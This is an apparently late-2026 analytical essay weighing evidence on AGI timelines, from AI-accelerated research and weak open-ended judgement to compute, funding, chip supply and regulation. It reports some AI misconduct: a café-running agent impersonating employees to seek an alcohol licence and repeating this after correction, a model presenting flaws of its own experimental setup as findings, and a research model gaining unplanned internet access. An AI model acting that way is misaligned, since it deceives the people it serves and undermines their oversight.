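Experiments that are quick to set up can replace some judgement. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher told METR that writing the code for an idea once took a day or two, so some experiments never happened. With AI's help, staff now try many more. A researcher who can test 20 ideas doesn't need to guess the best one in advance. This works for small experiments with clear results, but much less well for decisions about a new model's design, where a single test can take up a large share of a company's chips.

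AI is also getting better at tasks that come with looser instructions. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the company's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But a poor choice of research direction may take months to discover, whereas even a loosely specified coding task usually ends with a program that someone can run.

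Anthropic's next few models should help to show which explanation of its acceleration is right. If the company gained from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did, its scores should keep rising at about the current rate. If AI is driving the acceleration and nothing is limiting it, that rate should increase during 2027, and other companies with equally good agents should speed up too. A steady rate would be harder to interpret, because AI could also be contributing more each month while the research gets harder.

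## Work whose results cannot be checked quickly

Many tasks take months to show results, such as choosing a research direction, managing staff, advising a client and deciding what a company should sell. Training works best with fast, clear feedback, so the known routes may improve AI much less at these tasks than at programming. Wiblin considers this the strongest argument for doubting that AGI is close.

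### The argument in steps

1. Training rewards attempts that score well, so it needs many attempts and a quick, accurate score for each.
2. Much valuable work produces no such score. Its results appear late, depend partly on luck or divide expert opinion.
3. Models are therefore worse at this work and improve at it more slowly.
4. Skills learned on checkable tasks don't carry over well enough to make up the difference, and AI graders can't supply the missing feedback.
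5. AGI has to do almost all cognitive work, including open-ended work, so the routes stall before they reach it.

Few people dispute that training depends on feedback. Wiblin reports that METR and others have found that the amount of feedback on a task is the best single predictor of how fast AI improves at it. Epoch AI's study of the recent acceleration in programming and mathematics offers weak support for this. It found no speed-up on WeirdML, where models work without external tools, and Epoch suggests that companies had not focused reinforcement learning on that setup. But Epoch had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so it could easily have missed a speed-up.

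A lot of work also gives poor feedback, unlike adding up invoices, where a model in training gets a clear result within a second. Suppose a café is comparing two pricing policies, and one earns 5% more per month on average than the other. Weather, holidays and roadworks make profit vary from month to month, with a standard deviation of 30%. The café would have to try each policy for about 288 months, or 24 years, to tell with reasonable confidence which one earns more.

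Both sides agree that AI is currently worse at open-ended work than at checkable tasks. They disagree about whether it is also improving more slowly at open-ended work, and about how much skill will carry over from checkable tasks. No company has publicly measured this carry-over.

The conclusion also does not necessarily follow, because an AI that could do only the checkable parts of AI research might still help people find a training method that needs less feedback. The routes would then lead to AGI indirectly, though no one could predict how long that would take.

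### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has tested whether models can do the jobs of its own staff. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch scored each model's work by the share of requirements it met, using the requirements Epoch would set for a human employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

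The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this does not mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because models may be meeting the easier requirements first. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every result if an employee had submitted it.

One example shows why such work still needs supervision. When GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models, it allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It presented these missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own setup had caused them. A program that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a report would have accepted the work.

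Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two have almost the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a forecaster relying on it would have expected them to be about equally useful to Epoch.

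On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for training with AI graders. In one partial success, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points between the two rounds, while OpenAI's did not change. With so few tasks and human graders, part of that difference could be chance. Epoch also drops tasks that AI has mastered. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If all tasks counted equally, keeping the chart task and scoring it at 100% would have raised October's best average from 65% to about 68%.

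### Judging research

In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally beat an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and completed some tasks that no public model METR had tried could complete. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about how to measure success and which information mattered most. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

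In November, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that require judgement to METR's regular tests. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The same article reports that AI models have gotten better at designing evaluations. METR rated models "clearly below the bar" a year ago but rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". Its staff still found none of the designs useful, so the bar is presumably lower than the standard a design would have to meet for METR to use it.

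An Anthropic experiment gives a more favourable result, though it needs careful reading. According to Wiblin, the company selected cases where its researchers thought they had taken a wrong turn and asked Claude Mythos Preview what it would have done. The model suggested a better direction in 64% of these cases. Where researchers thought they had chosen well, AI suggested a better direction only 20% of the time. AI models judged which direction was better, knowing how the projects had turned out.

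A researcher doesn't know in advance which decisions will turn out badly. Suppose one decision in five is a mistake. Out of 100 decisions, a researcher who always followed the model's advice would improve about 13 of the 20 mistakes and 16 of the 80 good choices. The other 71 decisions would be no better and possibly worse. The model is therefore more useful as a source of second opinions than as a replacement for the researcher.

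AI companies' plans reflect this division of labour. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, which requires the kind of judgement that METR found weak in Claude Mythos 5.

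### Running a business

Running a business involves many small decisions and a few large ones, and the bank balance is a slow, noisy measure of how well it is run. Researchers have tried to test AI's ability to do this in simulations and with real shops. Wiblin collected the results as of July 2026.

In the simulation Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and tries to earn as much as possible from a vending machine. By July, models were finishing with about $10,000, while a year earlier they had typically finished with about $1,000. The test's creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000. If results kept growing tenfold a year, models would reach that level in about nine months.

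Reaching it would prove less than it seems to, because the best strategy in the simulation is to talk suppliers into selling their stock for almost nothing and to sell only high-margin items, which would not get a real business very far. Some recent models also score lower because companies have trained them to behave more ethically, and ruthless tactics earn more in the simulation. Still, models miss the best strategy because they don't stop to work out how to maximise profit, as a sensible person would.

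By contrast, Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. That game also requires planning, but it has fixed rules and every run ends in a clear win or loss.

In the AI Village project, agents organise things in the real world. They have raised $2,000 for charity, attracted 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park and recruited 39 participants for an experiment. In earlier years, agents lost track of what they were doing and needed people to intervene. They now get further, but spend too much time planning instead of acting.

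Andon Labs went further and put AI in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's agent, Mona, hired two baristas and manages them through a messaging app. It arranged electricity and broadband and applied to the police for permission to put tables outside. On most days, it orders the coffee and food on time.

Many of its mistakes were ones a new manager would be unlikely to make. It invented a floor plan for the outdoor seating application and ordered 120 eggs for a café that had no way to cook them. It also impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence. After someone told it to stop, it tried again under a different employee's name.

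| | Café in Stockholm | Shop in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Time in business | About two months | About three months |
| Bank balance at the start | $18,000 | $94,000 |
| Bank balance in July 2026 | $2,000 | $64,000 |
| Average fall per month | $8,000 | $10,000 |

These losses are hard to interpret because Andon Labs had no human manager running an identical business for comparison. Most of the shop's money went on rent, and many cafés run by people also fail. The agents' behavior is more informative. The San Francisco agent handles daily operations fairly well but gives almost no thought to long-term strategy, where it should be weakest if the argument about feedback is right.

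Wiblin describes the year's progress on such tasks as going "from catastrophic failure to mere failure". If an AI ran a shop at a profit and competed successfully with humans, he would take that as strong evidence that AI was close to doing whole jobs.

### Professional tasks on which AI does well

AI already does far better on professional work with clear instructions. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark consists of computer-based tasks from 44 professions, written by people with an average of 14 years of experience. In September 2025, graders preferred the best models' work to that of human professionals about 40% of the time. By July 2026, graders preferred the human professionals' work to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time.

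However, the graders also changed, from people for the original results to AI models for the later ones. Epoch's November test suggests that models are biased towards their own work. Wiblin accepts that human graders might be less generous, but argues that the models must have improved, because less than a year earlier AI graders had preferred the human work.

A second favourable result comes from Mercor, a company that builds tests with professionals. In its APEX-Agents benchmark, agents use ordinary office software to do tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting that would take several hours. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 in first place with 75.5%, ahead of the larger Fable 5.1 with 68.6%. Mercor has published the tasks, so developers can more easily train models on similar ones.

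These tests show that AI can do some work well even when there is no single right answer, such as writing a legal memo or a market analysis. But in the tests, someone has already gathered the relevant documents and made the decisions that are the hard part of many jobs, such as whether a memo is worth writing and what it should cover.

AA-Briefcase, which appeared in mid-2026, leaves more of that work to the model. Its tasks represent a month's work in areas such as product management and industry strategy, with thousands of disorganised files and people who want different things. Claude Fable 5 had the best result but met every requirement of a task only about 3% of the time.

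That figure makes the model look worse than it is. If a task had 20 independent requirements and a model met each one 84% of the time, it would meet all 20 in only 3% of attempts. The model could do most of the work well and still almost never produce a result that needs no corrections. An employer could save a lot of time by using it, but would still have to pay someone to find the errors.

### Is the gap closing?

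AI is clearly improving at open-ended work, but it could still fall further behind its own performance on checkable tasks. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months on checkable tasks and every seven months on open-ended ones, the ratio of the first to the second would double about every seven months.

Researchers cannot yet say which way the gap is moving, mainly because they have no common unit for the two kinds of work. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares the problem with measuring temperature. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but an extra point on a benchmark can represent a tiny improvement or an enormous one. Benchmark scores can therefore rank models without showing how much better one is than another.

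The results above illustrate this. The next table compares a year's progress on Vending-Bench 2 with a year's progress on GDPval, using $60,000 as the human level on Vending-Bench 2.

| | GDPval (clear instructions) | Vending-Bench 2 (open-ended) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting result | 40% of comparisons won | 1.7% of the human level |
| Result in July 2026 | About 95% | 17% of the human level |
| Rise in percentage points | 55 | 15 |
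| Result multiplied by | 2.4 | 10 |

AI improved faster on the clearly specified tasks when measured in percentage points, but faster at running the vending machine when measured as a ratio. GDPval is also close to its ceiling, so its score will soon stop rising even if models keep getting better. The gap will then seem to close.

Time horizons could in principle provide a common unit, because both kinds of task can be measured by how long they take people. But a researcher would need many open-ended tasks, people willing to spend weeks on each and graders who agree on what counts as success. Naam adds that benchmarks are full of neat tasks because the tasks have to be marked automatically. If researchers tidy up an open-ended task so that a program can mark it, the task stops being open-ended, and companies can train on it. According to Newsroom America, METR's Matt Putz expects trends on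 hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

Naam nevertheless argues that the gap between benchmark forecasts and real work is growing, based on four months of data from inside OpenAI. METR's ratings of evaluation designs and Fable 5.2's score at Epoch show that progress on open-ended work can be quick. There is good evidence that the gap is large, but not enough to show that it is growing.

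### Abilities that AI may lack

Some sceptics think better feedback would not be enough, because today's models lack abilities that people use in almost every job. They most often mention learning on the job, learning from a few examples, and originality.

#### Learning on the job

In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel did much to popularise this objection. Wiblin recalls a series of Patel's interviews about how AI could not do significant jobs until it became 100 times more reliable, learned continually or was redesigned in some other major way.

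A manager might tell a new insurance clerk that one client's claims need a second signature and that another client always sends the wrong form. After six months, the clerk has learned hundreds of such details and rarely needs help. An AI agent has only its notes, so it has to record the right details, find them when they matter and understand how they apply to a new case.

Optimists reply that notes may be enough. A model that could read six months of well-organised records before each task might do the job as well as the clerk, even without learning the way the clerk did. But this can fail, as it did at the Stockholm café, where Mona was clearly corrected for impersonating an employee and then did it again with a different name. A single anecdote can't show how common such failures are.

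#### Learning from few examples

In late 2025 the writer Yarrow Bouchard argued that general intelligence is largely the ability to learn quickly, so a large collection of slowly learned skills does not amount to it. Bouchard's main example was AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that played the strategy game StarCraft II at the level of the top players. AlphaStar first imitated records of human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Even on the very generous assumption that a 35-year-old professional has spent two-thirds of their life playing, they have played for about 23 years. By this measure, people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster than AlphaStar did.

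Bouchard adds that extra training can't make up for slow learning when there is little data to learn from. Privacy rules keep almost all psychotherapy sessions from being recorded, and business negotiations happen in private. Slow learning is also a problem when conditions change. A StarCraft player can adjust to an unfamiliar strategy within a few games, but a system that needs thousands of years of practice can't.

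The comparison leaves out a large advantage of software, which is that a company can train a model once and then copy it. If a million copies used a skill that took 60,000 years of practice, that would be about 22 days of practice per copy. Slow learning therefore matters little for a stable skill that many customers need, such as programming in a popular language. It matters much more for knowledge that only one workplace needs, because there are few examples to learn from and no other users benefit from the training.

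Models can also learn some things from examples in their input, without any change to their parameters. Epoch's October test suggests that this ability has limits. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart that showed too much. Hong and colleagues report that models did relatively badly at picking up patterns from examples.

#### Originality

The mathematical results of 2026 have refuted Bouchard's further claim that language models had never produced a correct and new idea in any academic field.

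A narrower version of the objection still holds, because people chose the mathematical problems. When the models had to propose their own ideas in Epoch's research tasks, they mostly reused old ones. AI can now solve a well-stated problem in an original way, but there is little evidence that it can reliably decide which new problems are worth solving.

#### The coding agents of late 2025

Recent history is the most effective reply to all these objections. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and expected it to take another decade to make them work. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4.5. In December tens of thousands of programmers found that they could leave an agent to do substantial projects, and Karpathy reversed his view within two months of his forecast.

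Wiblin could find no progress during that period on continual learning or the other supposed obstacles. The best explanation he has seen is that more data, compute and reinforcement learning made errors at each step rarer, until handing over a well-specified task was quicker than doing it oneself.

This should make people cautious about claiming that AI needs a particular ability to be useful. Agents proved useful without continual learning, which many sceptics had treated as a requirement. But these abilities should matter least in programming with clear instructions, because the code and its documentation contain most of what an agent has to know, and tests reveal many of its mistakes at once. The success of coding agents is therefore weak evidence about whether an agent could take over the insurance clerk's job.

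An employer could test whether an agent learns on the job by giving it and a new employee the same work for six months and counting the mistakes each makes every week. If the agent's error rate fell as fast as the employee's, it would be learning in the sense that matters to the employer, whether or not its parameters had changed.

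## What the money buys and what could cut it off

Every route described so far needs more compute each year, so the forecast of AGI within a few years depends on funding continuing to grow. Companies have found very large sums up to now. But chip production limits how much compute they can buy, and a growing share of the money has to come from investors and lenders who expect a return.

### Where a dollar goes

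If a law firm spends $100 on one of Anthropic's models through a cloud provider, a company that rents out computers, the provider keeps a cut and passes the rest to Anthropic. Compute makes up most of AI companies' expenses, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so more than half of Anthropic's spending goes on chips and the cost of running them. Anthropic uses some of that compute to answer the law firm's questions and some to train new models and run experiments. The rest of the spending covers researchers' pay and other expenses.

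The companies that own the data centres then spend the money on equipment and buildings. About 65% of Google's recent spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, and 35% went to data centres. Many of the servers contain chips that Nvidia designs and pays the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the advanced ones.

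Nvidia keeps a large part of its revenue as profit. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that its quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres. Net profit was $65.3 billion, or 56 cents of every dollar of revenue. For comparison, Todd puts Nvidia's AI chip sales for the whole of 2024 at about $100 billion in the 80,000 Hours article.

With more competition, the same spending could therefore buy more compute. Google already uses its own chips, called TPUs, which it develops with the chip company Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. The chips were also more powerful, so the compute Broadcom shipped doubled in three months.

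If all this produces a better model, the law firm spends more the following year and helps pay for the next round. But companies have to buy the chips first. Todd estimates that the final training run for a model of the size he expects in 2028 would cost about $6 billion, while the cluster of chips to run it would cost about $60 billion. The owner has to earn back the difference by using the cluster for other work.

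### Spending has outgrown the cash that paid for it

Capital spending is money for things a company will use for years, such as servers and buildings. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta's combined capital spending was more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That was 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, nearly three times as much as in 2024. Not all of this spending is for AI. For example, about $51 billion of Amazon's $79 billion in the quarter went to its cloud business.

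Fitzgerald thinks a total of $1 trillion is likely in 2027. That would be a rise of about 37%, slower than the growth of about 70% a year since 2024. If spending grew by 70% a year until 2030, the total would reach about $6 trillion, or roughly 6% of what the world now produces in a year.

The four companies used to pay for their data centres out of profits, with plenty to spare. Their combined free cash flow, the cash from operations left after capital spending, was $209 billion in the year to September 2025 and only $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the latest quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. The four companies will increasingly have to fund further growth from savings, borrowing and new investors.

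The spending also adds to costs in later years, as the servers and buildings lose value. Google expects servers to last about six years and data centres between seven and 40. If the data centres last 20 years on average, each dollar of capital spending loses about 13 cents of value a year. If the same rate applies to all four companies, a single year's capital spending adds roughly $90 billion a year to their costs, before electricity, staff or interest.

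That is close to the total annual revenue of the leading AI companies. The comparison is unfairly harsh because the same servers also earn money from ordinary cloud customers, advertising and search. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year and Microsoft's grew by 48%. Still, AI revenue has to grow a great deal to justify what companies have already bought.

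### The correction to OpenAI's revenue

In September 2026 several news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $70 billion. Mills (2026) corrects this to $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. The two figures count sales through partners differently.

When the law firm pays $100 through a cloud provider, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some sales made through partners. If the provider kept $20, the same sale would count as $100 at Anthropic and $80 at OpenAI. Both methods comply with American accounting rules. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies.

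Totals from before October may therefore be too high. Todd puts the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $100 billion at the end of September, but doesn't specify which OpenAI figure he used. If he used $70 billion, replacing it with $50 billion would lower the total to about $80 billion.

The higher OpenAI figure is the right one for measuring what customers spend on AI, because it counts both companies' revenue the same way. OpenAI's $50 billion is better for measuring what AI companies have left to spend on compute, but Anthropic's revenue then needs the same reduction.

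The bigger danger is that mixing accounting methods would distort the growth rate. Todd calculates that revenue was growing 5.5-fold a year over the first nine months of 2026. If his total included the $70 billion while his starting figure used OpenAI's normal method, the true rate would be about 4.1-fold. Revenue would then reach $10 trillion, the level he associates with AGI, in about 3.4 years instead of 2.7, which would delay his forecast but not overturn it.

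### How fast compute is growing

According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and any slowdown may reflect customers waiting for Nvidia's next chips.

The compute used to train notable models has grown faster than that, by about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, which uses Epoch AI's database. Both figures can be right because companies have been giving a larger share of their chips to training. That share can't keep growing indefinitely, and companies also need chips to serve customers.

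Recent runs already suggest a slower pace. GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate in the database, about 9.4 × 10^26 calculations. That is 47 times as many as GPT-4 used three and a half years earlier, or threefold growth a year. Actual growth could be faster, since about half of the notable models, including many of the newest, have no estimate.

Todd's run of 2 × 10^28 calculations would be 21 times larger than Astra's. With fourfold annual growth, a company could carry it out in late 2028, as he expects. With threefold growth, the date would slip to mid-2029, and with 2.5-fold growth, the current pace of chip sales, to early 2030.

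The leading AI companies could keep expanding their compute faster than the chip supply grows by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI thinks that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so they have some room to do this. Josh You of Epoch AI writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Once these companies have taken most of the available chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the total supply.

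Growth in raw compute also understates how much more the chips can do. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold while compute capacity rose 2.6-fold. Even so, Sevilla (2026) argues in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply.

Rental prices suggest that chips are in short supply. The cost of renting a chip normally falls by about 30% a year as newer chips replace it, but Todd found that it rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. By that autumn, Microsoft was limited more by a lack of available capacity than by a lack of money. In October, it lowered its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity. Its finance chief told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply."

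### Why growth will probably slow around 2028 to 2032

#### Chips

TSMC makes all of the world's leading AI chips. Until recently it used most of its advanced capacity for mobile phone chips, so AI chip production could grow much faster than total chip production by taking capacity from phones. AI chips now use about half of the most advanced capacity, so their share can double only once more.

After that, AI can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories, and the factories need ASML's machines. Todd cites the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel for the possibility that ASML, even at full stretch, could supply only enough machines to raise chip output by about 20% a year from 2029. If chips also became 30% more efficient each year, compute would grow by

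1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56 times a year

Compute that triples every year grows ninefold in two years. The same increase takes about five years if compute grows only 1.56-fold a year, because 1.56^5 is about 9.2. The delay is longer if compute was growing faster before the slowdown.

| Growth before the slowdown | Increase over two years | Time for the same increase at 1.56 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times a year | 6.25-fold | 4.1 years |
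| 3 times a year | 9-fold | 4.9 years |
| 4 times a year | 16-fold | 6.2 years |

The slowdown would take a few years to have its full effect. If installed compute had been growing 2.5-fold a year and annual growth in chip sales suddenly fell to 1.56-fold, installed compute would still grow 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.75-fold in the second, because each year's sales would be large compared with the chips already in use.

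Better algorithms would soften the slowdown further. If they kept providing a threefold gain each year, effective compute would grow 4.7-fold a year instead of twelvefold, and progress that takes two years at the faster rate would take a little over three. But researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so the threefold gain would probably shrink too. Todd estimates that the same progress could take five to seven years if growth in both compute and the research workforce slowed dramatically.

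This depends heavily on the 20% figure, one analyst's estimate of what a single company can do several years from now. If chip output grew by 40% a year instead, compute would grow 1.8-fold each year and the ninefold increase would take 3.7 years.

#### Memory and electricity

AI servers also need large amounts of memory. In December 2026, Android Authority reported the market researcher IDC's estimate that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available memory capacity. The shortage has pushed up the price of phones. As with advanced chips, AI companies can't keep doubling their share of the memory supply once they have half of it.

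AI data centres use tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Todd calculates that if chip sales stayed at their current level, AI chips would use 4% or more of American electricity by 2028. Other estimates for that year range from 3.5% to 8.4%. Ten times as many chips would need 40% or more, unless they became more efficient. The United States could build enough power plants to supply them, but it would take years, and planning rules or a shortage of skilled workers could delay construction.

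#### Researchers

OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 in March 2025. If it kept growing tenfold every four years, it would employ nearly a million people by 2035. Not all of its staff are researchers, but AI companies can't keep adding people with rare skills nearly that fast. Todd expects the research workforce to keep growing easily until about 2030, and its growth to slow after that unless AI can do the researchers' work by then.

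#### Could more money remove the limits?

Optimists reply that these industries have never had customers with trillions of dollars to spend. TSMC's capital spending over the past five years came to about $150 billion, less than Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent in the third quarter of 2026 alone. TSMC could invest far more if customers guaranteed the sales. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so data centres could pay two or three times the usual price for it and still make money.

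This is a good argument against a permanent limit, but a weaker one against a slowdown. A factory for advanced chips takes years to build, and so do the machines that go into it. To raise output in 2029, TSMC and ASML would have to commit extra money well before they could know whether AI would earn trillions. If it didn't, both would be left with expensive unused capacity.

The limits therefore make a slowdown likely between 2028 and 2032, unless AI earns enough by then to pay for a much larger supply chain or can speed up research with the chips available. Even in a slowdown, compute would keep growing by more than 50% a year.

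### What if revenue disappoints?

Chip supply limits how fast spending can grow, but investors could stop the growth sooner. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, the same as two months earlier, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The accounting correction does not explain this plateau, because both figures use OpenAI's own method.

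If OpenAI's revenue had been tripling every year, it would have risen by about 20% in two months and reached $60 billion. The company had expected even more, since $50 billion was about 20% below its internal target. Landymore (2026) notes in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters.

OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year. A source familiar with its finances told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet. That would last almost three years at the present rate, but only about 15 months if the shortfall doubled each year. OpenAI is also having trouble completing a $20 billion funding round, even though it has reduced the amount and the valuation it is asking for.

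It replies that the technology is still at an early commercial stage. Its annualised revenue from business customers doubled in the third quarter, and its advertising business is growing quickly. Two months is also a short time, and the main explanation seems to be that customers disliked one model, GPT-6.2. Some of them may have gone to competitors. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November, and by early December its shares were trading 45% above their initial price.

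So OpenAI's plateau is weak evidence about demand for AI in general. The industry's total revenue is a better guide. If OpenAI earned half of that total and stayed flat for a year while everyone else's revenue tripled, the total would still double. But doubling is well short of the growth Todd extrapolates to 2030. A year of flat revenue across the industry would be a far more serious warning than OpenAI's plateau.

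Disappointing revenue would delay progress more than stop it. Todd thinks investors might refuse to pay for $10 billion training runs if growth ended now. But companies have already built, or nearly built, large enough clusters, and several, including Google, Meta and xAI, could attempt such a run without waiting for AI revenue. The run after that, at a hundred times the scale, would be much less likely.

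### Cheap open models

An open model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, so many companies can offer it and compete on price. If open models became nearly as good as the best paid ones, the leading companies could lose the profits that pay for research.

Most Chinese developers release open models, so their lag behind the American frontier gives some idea of how long a leading company has before an open model matches its own. Epoch AI finds that this lag has averaged seven months since 2023. If a company spends $10 billion training a model and an open one matches it seven months later, the company has to make about $1.4 billion a month in extra profit to recover the cost by then. This is demanding but possible, since the leading companies' combined revenue is about $8 billion a month. A $100 billion model would require about $14 billion a month in extra profit.

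Prices are already under intense pressure. In Epoch AI's newsletter of 8 October 2026, Stewart summarises research showing that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology in history. Amazon also released its first open model, Ergo, in early December.

Optimists can point out that revenue has more than tripled every year since 2022, even though open models were close behind throughout. Many customers will pay for the best model because a mistake in an important contract or program costs far more than the difference in price. This argument holds only while the best models keep improving in ways customers notice. If they stalled, open models would catch up within months, and margins would collapse just as the leaders needed money to start improving their models again.

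Cheap open models could end the race to train ever larger models by making it impossible to earn back the cost. They wouldn't stop AI from improving, since their developers also do research and low prices attract more users.

### A fall in the stock market

Share prices already react sharply to news about AI spending. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% in October in its largest one-day fall ever, although its cloud business was booming. AI shares also fell when the correction to OpenAI's revenue came out (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). On 4 December, shares in the data-centre company CoreWeave fell 12% after the news of OpenAI's plateau.

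A lasting fall would matter more now than in 2024, when the largest companies could pay for everything out of spare cash. Anthropic's $81 billion would cover about two years of compute at its current rate of spending. If that spending kept quadrupling every year, the money would run out in less than a year, unless revenue made up the difference.

Long contracts would keep some of the spending going. At the end of September, Google had committed to buy $924 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies in future years. Such commitments protect suppliers from a brief panic, but they would make a long slump worse, because the buyer has to pay even if demand disappears.

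The chips companies already own would also keep working. Compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year Li measured, so chips added that year made up about 60% of the total by the end of it. The table shows what would happen to installed compute if purchases stopped growing or fell, assuming no old chips wear out.

| New compute bought each year | Growth in installed compute, first year | Second year |
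|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing at the current pace | 2.6-fold | 2.6-fold |
| Stays at the current level | 1.6-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Falls by half | 1.3-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Stops completely | None | None |

Even if purchases fell by half, the compute available to researchers would still grow each year. A crash would therefore probably delay AGI by several years, mainly by postponing larger training runs. Past funding collapses in AI lasted much longer, but they came before AI had large numbers of paying customers.

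### War over Taiwan

A Chinese invasion of Taiwan could cause the outcome in the last row of the table. Todd expects that it would destroy most of TSMC's factories and halt the supply of AI chips. In February 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 25% chance of an invasion before 2030. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of an invasion in the three years left is about 16%, though a forecast this old is only a rough guide.

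Most existing compute would survive. In Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. American companies could keep improving algorithms and training models on those chips. TSMC already has a plant in Arizona, and Todd thinks an enormous effort to build more factories in the United States could restore supply within a couple of years. War might also lead governments to spend far more on AI.

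Two years looks optimistic for replacing most of the world's advanced chip production, especially if the war also disrupted trade and TSMC lost many of its engineers. Losing these factories would damage the supply of compute more than any other interruption, because no amount of money could replace them quickly. It would still delay progress by years rather than end it permanently.

### Regulation and deliberate pauses

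Governments could slow AI on purpose. Todd thinks this and AI's weakness at open-ended work are the two biggest reasons to expect slower progress. A government could limit the size of training runs, require approval before a company trains or releases a model, or refuse permission for data centres and power plants. Because so much of the world's compute is in the United States, American rules would have the largest direct effect.

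He doubts that even a severe crackdown would last, because AI offers such large military and economic advantages. An American limit would also give China time to catch up. If Chinese companies are seven months behind and kept up their pace, the United States would lose its lead in less than a year under a strict American pause. An agreement between the two countries would remove that problem. He expects rapid progress until 2028, but he explicitly assumes that nobody reaches a collective agreement to slow down.

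AI companies have also paused their own work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In August, Axios reported an earlier two-week pause that covered only some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning.

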